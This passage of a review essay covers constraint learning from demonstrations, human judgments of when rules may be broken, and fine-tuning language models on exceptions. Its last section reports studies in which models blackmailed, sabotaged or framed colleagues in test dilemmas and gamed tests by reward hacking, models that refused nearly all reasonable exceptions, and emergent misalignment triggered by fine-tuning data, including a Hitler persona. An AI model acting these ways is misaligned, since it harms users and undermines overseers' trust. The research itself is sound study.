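SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 92% compared with an agent that had no constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that it balances safety and reward better than VICRL, which tends to become so cautious that it fails at harder tasks. This fits the results for the button and pushing tasks, but in the circle task VICRL earned almost the same reward with less than a fifth of the safety cost. The results also vary a lot between training runs. In the button task, SafeQIL's safety cost was 70, with a standard deviation of 73 over three runs. In three of the four tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL without any violations, so being cautious worked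 less well than knowing the constraint.

### Too late to stop

A learner with perfect demonstrations and unlimited computing power may still not recover the constraint the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car one metre from the tree at full speed.

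A driver who never crashes never enters the tube or the failure set. Banning the whole tube therefore leads to the same driving as banning only the failure set, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which ban the driver was following.

Qadri and colleagues then show that an ideal learner recovers the tube. In their proof, the learner compares how often a state turns up in its own unconstrained driving and in the demonstrations:

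*c*(*s*) = log (learner's visits to *s* / demonstrator's visits to *s*).

The unconstrained learner visits each state at least some of the time. The demonstrator does the same outside the tube but never enters it. The cost is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and slows at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. A porter's loaded trolley that moves at 2 metres per second and slows at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 4 metres. A delivery robot that brakes four times as hard needs 1 metre at the same speed. If the robot learned from watching trolleys approach a glass door, it would learn never to travel at that speed within 4 metres of the door. This constraint is too strict for the robot, because the real rule is only not to hit the door.

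Moving a constraint in the other direction, from an agile vehicle to a sluggish one, is less simple. If the demonstrator's vehicle can stop or turn almost instantly, its tube is practically the same as the failure set, and a sluggish vehicle that plans ahead can work out how early to brake. But the robot's constraint would be too loose for a trolley whose controller checks only whether its present state is forbidden, because by the time the trolley reached the 1-metre line it could no longer stop. Qadri and colleagues add that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle can be too strict even for a more sluggish one, which has to avoid both the first vehicle's tube and every state from which it would inevitably enter that tube.

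Qadri and colleagues checked the theory with a simulated car that had to get round a circular obstacle. One version had more than twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. The learner saw about 200 demonstrations from each, with different starting points and goals. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the tube calculated by a separate solver, and the less agile car's constraint was visibly larger. The team thinks earlier researchers overlooked the difference between the tube and the obstacle because they mostly used agile systems, for which the two are hard to tell apart.

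As a remedy, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. For the trolley and the robot, this would leave only the 1-metre zone forbidden. It would not help in a hospital that has only trolleys.

All this assumes that the demonstrator never fails. If the demonstrator crashed even once, the data would include some states inside the tube, and the formula would give those states a finite cost. The learner would then be too permissive about the approach to the door as well as the door itself.

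### Places nobody had a reason to go

Another weakness of the cost formula is that it returns infinity for any state the demonstrators never visited, whatever the reason. The proof avoids this by assuming that they sometimes visit every safe state, but real demonstrators have no reason to. In their robot tests, Liu and colleagues call it reasonable to infer that places no expert visited must be unsafe. In their maps of the constraints learned in 7 × 7 grids, the forbidden areas were usually larger than the real ones. Most of the methods still matched the demonstrator's policy well, because an agent with the same start and goal has no more reason to enter those areas than the demonstrator had, but the extra bans would matter if the goal moved.

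If the wall had a third gap, at cell Y, a trip through it would take 12 steps, so the demonstrator, who takes the 8-step route, would never use it either. Ten trips by the 8-step route favour a ban on X by about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1 but a ban on Y by only 1.2 to 1, because someone in a hurry would avoid Y even if it were allowed. A learner that forbids whatever it hasn't seen would ban both X and Y, even though the evidence for a ban on Y is much weaker.

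*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds the distinction into its method. The learner first uses the demonstrations to model how actions change the state. It then takes a stretch of 24 recorded steps, randomly alters the actions in 64 ways, and simulates the result of each version. For each one, it adds the reward collected during the simulation to an estimate of the reward still to come. A version counts as evidence of a constraint only if its total is higher than that of the demonstrator's own actions.

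The justification is a short proof by contradiction. If the demonstrator behaved optimally, they would have taken any higher-reward alternative that broke no constraint, so a higher-reward alternative they didn't take must break the constraint at some step. A trip through Y earns less reward than the recorded one, so it gives no reason to forbid anything. The learner also never has to observe unsafe behaviour.

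The proof doesn't identify which step is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues raise the average cost of the whole simulated stretch, so some permitted steps are also penalized, which could make the learned constraint too strict near its boundary.

In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and the real forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs a set of runs that may include violations. But they had every method mark the 15% of the maze with the highest learned cost as forbidden, so the score shows whether a method puts its bans in the right places but gives little indication of whether it would ban too much if it set its own threshold.

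In five tasks with simulated robots, agents trained with the new method broke the constraint 35% to 97% less often than those trained with ICSDICE. On a task that limits the speed of a four-legged robot, violations fell from 88 to 3 steps in every 1,000. Average reward rose in two tasks and fell in the other three.

The method depends on demonstrators who are efficient as well as obedient. If a porter takes the long way round to chat to a colleague, the learner counts the shorter route as forbidden because it would have earned a higher reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a different way to deal with unvisited places, in which the learner chooses start and goal points and asks for demonstrations between them. In the wall example, the learner could ask for a trip on which Y is the shortest way through.

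### A constraint for emergencies

Several of these methods could represent an exception tied to a circumstance, provided the circumstance is part of the state. If the state includes whether there is an emergency, for example, a learner could use the porters' 100 trips to assign a low cost to entering the corridor during an emergency and a high cost to entering it at any other time. Gaurav and colleagues' highway constraint works this way to some extent. It depends on both a car's speed and the gap to the car in front, so it can allow a speed on an open road that it forbids in traffic.

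None of the experiments tests this with a rule that has a real exception. Liu and colleagues mention that drivers leave more room behind trucks and slow down on crowded roads, but their highway tests use fixed limits of 40 metres per second and a 20-metre gap. A low cost for emergency entries also would not rule out panic as the reason for them. And a supervisor could not check a neural network for a readable exception clause like the ones FOLD learns, because it has none.

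A soft constraint that depends only on position can still produce what looks like an exception. The porters entered the corridor on 12 of their 100 trips, so suppose the limit is 0.12 entries per trip. If the reward makes speed more valuable in emergencies, an agent trained on the same mix of trips will use its allowance there first, entering in all 10 emergencies and on 2 other trips, as the porters did.

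The resemblance disappears when the mix of trips changes. An agent trained with the same constraint for a ward with no emergencies would use the whole allowance on ordinary trips, entering on 12 in every 100 to save a little time. If it were trained for a ward with 30 emergencies in every 100 trips, it would enter in 12 of those emergencies and take the long way round in the other 18. The constraint is too loose for the first ward and too strict for the second because it records how often porters enter but not why.

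Including emergencies in the state avoids this, but only if the robot has observed some. Zhang and colleagues' simulated alternatives all start from states that a demonstrator reached. If no emergency occurred while the robot was watching, it has no evidence about the corridor in an emergency, and its behaviour in the first one will depend on how the network happens to extrapolate from ordinary trips.

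## How people judge and learn exceptions

People can judge exceptions they have never come across. For example, a porter who had never seen an emergency would still have an opinion about using the isolation corridor during one. Such judgments are the usual standard for deciding whether an exception is justified.

### Who may jump the queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant considered a line at a deli (12 cases), a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six). Each case gave a different reason for cutting, and participants answered yes or no to whether the person could do so. One customer at the deli has dropped a soup spoon and wants a new one, and another is diabetic and urgently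 needs sugar. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

They also estimated how the jump would affect the person jumping, three people at different points in the queue, and the whole queue combined. Finally, they estimated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. Half the participants made these estimates before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases.

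One simple exception would let people go to the front if they don't want the queue's main service. Someone could then skip the queue for a new spoon or a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if the soda takes no longer to serve. However, the exception wouldn't cover the diabetic, who wants to buy something, or a person in the bathroom queue who is about to vomit.

Approval also varied by degrees from case to case, whereas a simple exception should produce near-unanimous verdicts. Awad and colleagues take this as a first hint that people are not applying a simple rule. This is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if every participant applied a simple rule but they didn't all apply the same one.

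Participants were less likely to let someone jump the line when they thought the effects on other people would be worse. Their verdicts were most closely related to their answers to "what if everyone did that?" The benefit to the person jumping had no detectable influence, which is surprising because the diabetic's need seems to be the only reason for an exception. Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, but people's reasons for jumping also differed, so the place itself may not matter.

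Awad and colleagues' model has three layers: a description of the scenario, a person's estimates of the consequences, and the verdict. A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents quick rule-following ("nobody jumps the queue at security"), while the route through the estimates represents slower thinking about outcomes, or about what everyone could agree to.

### What if everyone did that?

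Universalisation means judging an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. One person who doesn't vote almost never changes a national election, but if everyone felt free to stay at home, democracy would be in trouble. If the test were to imagine everyone actually doing the act, rather than feeling free to do it, becoming a dentist would count as wrong, because a world in which everyone was a dentist would go badly.

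Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) reported in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that adults make judgements of this kind spontaneously and that children show a similar pattern. But the researchers helped some participants by telling them, in a story about a fishing village, how many people could adopt a new hook before the fish ran out.

In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) left participants to work out the consequences for themselves. In their video game, eight characters queue to collect water, and one leaves the line to go straight for it. Forty-nine people rated how acceptable this was on 39 maps, and another 50 rated how things would go if everyone felt free to do it.

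To predict the ratings, Kwon and colleagues simulated all eight characters on each map heading for the water by the shortest path, each treating the others as obstacles. They compared the total time this took with the total time if everyone stayed in line. Nobody loses much on an open map with plenty of water, but when there is only a single narrow path to a well, the characters block each other and everyone is slower.

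On one narrow map, the character who pushed in reduced the group's total time, but participants judged the act wrong. A model based only on the actual outcome would have classified the act as a justified exception.

Across all the maps, a statistical model that combined universalisation with four measures of the actual outcome had a correlation of 0.89 with the average moral rating, compared with 0.84 without universalisation. The gain was modest, but a standard measure that penalises extra variables also favoured the full model. People's answers about everyone leaving the line agreed well with the simulation (0.84). However, answers about the same map changed with how well things had gone for the one character who actually left, so they were not pure forecasts.

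Universalisation could help a robot with exceptions that nobody has used yet. The hospital robot has never seen a burst pipe on the other route, but it could simulate every porter using the corridor whenever a pipe bursts and check whether infections would rise. It could do the same for "when the porter is tired", and would probably find that one tired porter does little harm but a whole night shift does a lot. Both simulations need good models of infection and of how porters behave. People are unlikely to run the full calculation, since for an abandoned queue they would have to work out how each person plans around what the others will do. *How do People Universalize?* compares simpler methods they might use, from quick rules of thumb to deeper searches.

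### An exception people could agree to

White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, used game theory to work out when people in a queue would agree to an exception. A person with little to lose by waiting might let an urgent case go first, in the expectation that others will do the same in return one day. This arrangement is stable if

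δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [*c*_L/(*c*_H − *c*_L)] × 1/[α(1 − α)].

Here *c*_H and *c*_L are the costs of waiting for urgent and ordinary cases, α is the share of cases that are urgent, and δ is how much people value a future queue compared with the present one.

Suppose waiting is five times as bad for an urgent case as for a non-urgent one. If half of all cases are urgent, the arrangement holds when δ is at least 0.5. If only one in ten is urgent, δ must be at least 0.74, because people in the queue rarely expect to need the favour themselves. The threshold is also 0.74 if nine in ten are urgent, because there are too many requests. Whether an exception is acceptable therefore depends partly on how often it comes up, which a learner can't find out from a single violation.

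White and colleagues tested this with stories about children queuing for a snack. Their model also included the purpose of the queue, which they described as "if you pay the cost of waiting, you should get the reward". A child who wants only a napkin can skip the queue without defeating that purpose, and one who queued properly but received a bag of half-crushed cookies has a claim to go back to the front.

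In the first study, with 48 participants, a model that used only the queue's purpose fitted the verdicts better than one that used only the game theory, and a model that used both fitted best. The combined models' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with average verdicts in this study and in a second one with 200 participants. White and colleagues set the models' parameters using the same data, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would predict verdicts on new stories.

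### Learning from people who disagree

Average judgments hide a lot of disagreement between people. In a short follow-up with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) tested how well several models could predict each participant's yes or no. Their best version and XGBoost, the classifier also used in the FOLD-R++ tests, were both right only 78.7% of the time, even though they were given the place, the reason and the participant's own estimates of the consequences.

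That figure suggests that, on average, no more than about 80% of people agreed with the majority verdict. A model given only the case could always predict the majority's verdict, so if the majority had averaged 90%, the models should have scored about 90%.

People also seem to differ in the considerations they use. Kwon and colleagues analysed each participant separately and found that universalisation helped to predict the ratings of 64% of participants. The number of places other people lost in the line helped for 59%, and the group's total time helped for 51%. No participant condemned every case of leaving the line. White and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, which their model treats as random variation.

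A learner that treats disagreement as random will mistake consistent minority views for errors. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would let a late traveller through. A learner that has to give one answer outputs yes and counts the other 40 verdicts as errors, as ILASP3 did with its mislabelled graphs. But if the same 40 people would refuse every late traveller, their verdicts are consistent, and the learner has only adopted the majority's answer.

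The 60% is also not the probability that the exception is valid, so the hospital robot couldn't use it directly in its rule for weighing harms. If 60% of ward sisters approve of emergency entries, the robot may need to know which sister is on duty, or who has the authority to decide for all of them.

### How people infer that a norm exists

Participants in the queue studies were told the rule. In everyday life, people often have to infer rules from other people's behaviour, which could also reflect what those people want. Tan and Ong's 2019 model keeps norms and desires separate for this reason.

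Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, used a more artificial task. Participants watched groups of cartoon characters, some of which moved in a straight line, and estimated the probability of a norm before and after watching. In the first experiment, their estimates started near 50% and rose with the number of characters that followed the pattern.

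The second experiment added characters that broke the pattern. Participants' belief in the norm fell below 50% when only a quarter of the characters followed the pattern, and was near 50% when half did. When three-quarters followed it, participants thought the norm more likely than not, despite the characters that broke it.

Duan and colleagues conclude that people update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule. Their evidence against a simpler model, in which people just track frequencies, is less firm. After they allowed for differences between conditions in the first experiment, the 95% interval for the Bayesian model's effect ran from −0.04 to 0.99, which just includes zero. The interval for the frequency model was far wider, so the comparison favours the Bayesian model but is not conclusive.

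In a third experiment, people could infer norms without first inferring desires. This need not conflict with Tan and Ong's littering story, in which desires mattered. Desires may have explained little in the cartoon task because a cartoon character has no obvious reason to prefer a straight line, whereas people have obvious reasons to drop litter.

### To whom a rule applies

In Duan and colleagues' experiment, nothing distinguished the characters that broke the pattern from the others, so participants had no reason to think the norm didn't apply to them. Belonging to another group could be such a reason. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) studied how people decide whether a rule covers one group or everyone in *Rational learners and parochial norms*.

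In one experiment, 480 adults learned about an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from the same group, each with the comment "This is against the rule." They then judged whether the rule also applied to a ribbon-wearer from the other group.

Suppose Glerks are 20% of the island. If the rule covers everyone, four violators chosen at random would all be Glerks only once in 625 times (0.2⁴), whereas if it covers only Glerks, they always would be. Each further violator who is a Glerk is more evidence for the narrower rule. Psychologists call this the size principle, and people can use it to learn who is exempt from a rule without being told.

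The unbiased learner in the table starts with equal belief in the narrow and broad rules. The last column shows how strongly a learner would have to favour the broad rule at the start to match the participants, if we treat the share of participants as a probability.

| Violators' group, as share of island | Participants who applied the rule to the other group | Unbiased learner | Starting odds needed for the broad rule |
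|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 70% | 50% | 2.3 to 1 |

Participants responded to group size in the predicted direction but favoured broad rules much more than the unbiased learner did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior bias towards inclusive rules. A fixed bias can't be the whole explanation, because the starting odds would have to vary by a factor of about 100. Participants may have given the coincidence less weight than the formula does, perhaps because they didn't think of the four violators as a random sample.

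A second study tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight responded to group size much as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whether the violators came from a group of 20% or 80%. If norms often apply only to certain people, these younger children will learn rules that are too strict.

Limits like these also affect what a learner should conclude when an outsider breaks a rule. Suppose the hospital robot watches porters make 40 trips and infection-control nurses make 10. The porters enter the isolation corridor on one trip, and the nurses enter on all of theirs. If the rule is "nobody enters", people break it on 11 of the 50 trips (22%), and it looks weak. If the rule is "porters don't enter", it doesn't cover the nurses, and porters break it on only one of their 40 trips (2.5%). By treating the nurses' entries as evidence that the rule has a narrower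 scope, the robot can be more confident that it applies to porters than if it had pooled all the trips.

A nurse in this example can enter without an excuse, while a porter needs one, such as an emergency. A learner can write both limits on the rule as conditions in a formula, and some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's candidate norms already apply only to agents that look like cleaners. But the robot should narrow the rule to exclude nurses only if nobody criticises them for entering. If the ward sister scolds nurses as well as porters, the rule covers both groups and nurses follow it less often.

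People also learn what kinds of limits to expect in rules. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) discusses rules that forbid causing an outcome on purpose but not merely letting it happen. In an earlier study by Nichols and others, participants needed only one example of a violation to infer that a new rule was of this type. The 2017 paper suggests that they had learned to expect this from other rules, most of which are of the same type.

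The hospital robot could use the same idea to pick out likely exceptions. If most other hospital rules give way in emergencies, the robot might start with odds of 1 to 5 for an emergency exception, instead of the 1 to 50 in the earlier ten-trip example. Multiplying these odds by the 21 to 1 evidence from those trips would give odds of 4.2 to 1 in favour of the exception.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

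English-speaking children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense even though "went", "saw" and many other verbs don't follow the rule. The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, gives a precise limit. A learner applies a rule over *N* items to new cases only if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

*e* ≤ *N*/ln *N*.

The limit comes from calculating how long it takes to find the right form of a word. A learner without a rule searches a list of all *N* words, starting with the most common. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common word is 1/*n* as frequent as the first, the average search takes about *N*/ln *N* steps. A learner with a rule checks the list of *e* exceptions first, so each regular word takes *e* steps before the rule applies. Once *e* exceeds about *N*/ln *N*, it is quicker to memorise every word.

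| Items | Exceptions allowed | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1,085 | 11% |

In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport taught children an artificial language with nine nonsense nouns. When five nouns followed the rule and four were exceptions, the children applied the rule to every new noun. When three followed the rule and six were exceptions, the children did not extend it to new nouns, even though they heard the regular form often.

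The result fits the principle, but it also fits the much simpler rule of following the majority. An experiment could distinguish the two by using a language with 12 regular nouns and eight irregular ones, because most of the nouns would be regular but the principle allows only six exceptions among 20.

Children's general preference for consistency may also explain some of the generalisation in the nine-noun experiment. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* that deaf children who learn American Sign Language from parents who are not native users make their parents' inconsistent usage more regular. But this preference wouldn't explain why the children in the experiment held back from generalising when six nouns were exceptions. The derivation also depends on the assumption that people search their memory one word at a time.

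The Tolerance Principle is a theory of grammar, and applying it to norms is conjecture. If it did apply, the limit on exceptions would grow with the data, unlike ILASP3's fixed number of examples, but more slowly than Gaglione and colleagues' fixed share of errors. It would allow more exceptions than a 10% tolerance until there were about 22,000 items.

It is also unclear what counts as an item. If each of the porters' 100 trips is an item, the rule against entering the corridor survives, because 12 entries are fewer than 21. But Yang counts words, not uses of them, so "went" is one exception however often people say it. Counted that way, emergencies would be one exception no matter how many times porters entered because of them. The robot would first have to sort the trips into kinds, deciding which entries share a reason and which are separate mistakes.

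## Language models trained on examples that break a rule

Language models learn from text in which people make, excuse and condemn exceptions, yet they can still learn rules that are too strict or too loose. Developers often correct this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. How far the model generalises from those examples depends partly on whether they come with a reason.

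### A cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave ten scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 language models. Each scenario states a policy and describes six versions of a case that breaks it. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs from $10.01 to $25, depending on the version. The table shows how many people made an exception in some of the cases.

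| Policy | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | The flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at red lights | Someone has fainted up ahead and the road is empty | 83.3% |
| Give same-day food stamps only to families earning $150 a month or less | The family earns $151 | 79.1% |
| Take back shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
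| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The models refused almost everything. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, and Google's Gemini models, which were the most flexible, were stricter in 48.

Telling the models to use a particular ethical theory hardly helped. When told to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. Asking GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, to reason step by step only reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

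In 2022, Jin and colleagues published an earlier test, MoralExceptQA, in which models had to predict when people would allow someone to break a rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. According to DiSorbo and colleagues, models did little better than chance and tended to predict that people would allow everything or nothing. The models in the newer study all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so its refusal rates may not apply to current models.

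### Verdicts and explanations

DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the participants' answers, one scenario at a time. They trained some versions on the yes-or-no verdicts alone and others on the verdicts followed by the person's explanation. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
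|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Verdicts only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Verdicts with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Verdicts with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Only the GPT-4o results support DiSorbo and colleagues' claim that explanations are critical. For GPT-4o, 50 answers with explanations helped more than 303 without, whereas Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The GPT-4o figures also cover just four or five scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected so much of the training data.

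The explanations were also short, and each came after the verdict. A model that answers in this format outputs yes or no before it writes a reason, so the reason can't affect the answer. Any benefit has to come from how training on the explanations changed the model.

Both models applied some of what they had learned to new scenarios. Oddly, Gemini did better on scenarios it had not trained on than on those it had. This may be because the transfer figure pools the refusal rates of several models before comparing them with people's, which would let errors in opposite directions cancel out.

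The fine-tuned models had learned something about which exceptions people find easier to accept, and had not just become more lenient. DiSorbo and colleagues tested this by shuffling the versions of each case, so that a model's answers about flour at $10.01 might be compared with people's answers about flour at $25. The models matched people best when the versions were in their true order.

Matching refusal rates is a strange goal for an individual agent. If 60% of people would deliver a pizza to a house 10.01 miles away, a model that matches them perfectly delivers to six out of ten customers at that distance and turns away the other four for no reason. A model that always delivers would follow the majority and treat customers alike, but its refusal rate would be 40 points below people's. Most of the untrained models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time,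 so some of their gap comes from consistency. Consistency can't explain the whole gap, because at the same setting the models fine-tuned on verdicts refused only 54% (GPT-4o) and 62% (Gemini) of cases overall.

The comparison also uses the participants as the standard, although none set the policy. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

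### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for explanations. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and were trying to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

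The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, using temporary instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values as well as do the right thing. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) reduced it to about 1%.

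A much smaller dataset, of 3 million tokens, did as well as the larger one, though it contained no such dilemmas. In it, a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice. On a broader assessment of behaviour, the model trained on this advice also did better than models trained on the dilemmas. The broader assessment matters because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

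Reasons may not be the only cause of the improvement. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting probably improved the advice as well as the reasoning. The comparison between 15% and 3% better isolates the effect of reasons, since the assistant acts well in both sets of dilemmas. It suggests that a model learns little about why an action is correct from seeing the action alone.

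### The same code with and without a purpose

Reasons can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others, it is called emergent misalignment.

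Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks. In the original experiment's control group, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero.

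The insecure code may be permitted here because a teacher needs examples, or it may come from an assistant that disregards rules. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose prevents misalignment because it explains the code without assuming that the assistant means harm.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model infers the character of the code's author, starting with a 1% probability that the author is malicious. A malicious author puts a flaw in half of all programs, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 1% of them. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability rises to 34% after one and 96% after two. But if the user asked for the flaw, a well-meaning author would include it about as readily as a malicious one, so the odds hardly change. A higher probability of malice would also change how the model predicts the same author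 will behave in other conversations, so the damage would spread beyond code.

The flaws appear in every example, so they are hard to explain as mistakes. The learner has to decide whether they were permitted or show bad character.

### Stating the permission during training

If a stated purpose stops bad behaviour from spreading, developers could add one to training data they can't clean up. Two teams tested this independently in 2025 and later agreed to call it inoculation prompting. During training, the developers ask for the bad behaviour in the prompt, or say there that it is acceptable. Afterwards they remove that prompt and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

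In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a small model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction that it always responds in Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English capitals 75% of the time under one test prompt and 35% under another, although no training answer was in English. A model trained without the instruction almost always answered in Spanish capitals.

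They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) in the insecure code examples. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment, though the models still wrote insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found a similar effect in three smaller models, where strong inoculation prompts reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

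The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, wanted to stop the narrow behaviour itself (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). One of their datasets taught reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. Every program in it passed the visible test by returning a fixed answer and failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for that kind of program, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without the request. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct programs than it had before training on this dataset.

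They also found that prompts could be chosen by how strongly they produced the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, prompts that produced it more strongly gave better protection against it after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the model didn't follow instructions well enough to respond to any of the prompts. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

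Anthropic uses the method in training Claude. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced the broader misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues, notes that general permissions work well in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on ready-made examples needs prompts that describe the particular misbehaviour.

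*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) mentions a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, although the paper's own experiments found a benefit. To avoid sycophancy, a model has to correct the user's false claim as well as stop agreeing with it, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely did both.

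### Permission that leaks

Language models can get wrong both when a permission applies and what it allows. For example, porters who are allowed to enter the corridor in an emergency are still barred from it at other times, and they must still wash their hands during an emergency.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training models to write insecure code for a legitimate purpose affected their behaviour outside coding. They put ordinary questions inside a request that mentioned preparing for a class and a legitimate purpose, and stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1's misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%. In one misaligned answer, a model asked about women and men replied that women belong in the kitchen.

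Another experiment used training data that mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. A model trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned roughly when the bad behaviour occurred, but had generalised it from poisoning fish to being harmful in other ways when the sea came up.

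Inoculation prompts can also fail to limit a behaviour to the circumstances they describe. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads a model to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. When the training data included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models almost never called themselves Hitler in tests without a system prompt. Models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was used in the tests, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many of the models.

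A different inoculation prompt, about answering the way a well-known person from the 20th century might, leaked much less. Only that prompt and close paraphrases brought the persona back. Developers may therefore find it hard to predict from a permission's wording how far it will spread.

Leakage was smaller when the model trained on its own answers. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When later tests used the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. When the prompt asked for right answers instead, the model trained on its own wrong answers showed no misalignment.

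Including written reasoning in the training examples also seemed to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. It still fell to 6.3% when the team removed the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning.

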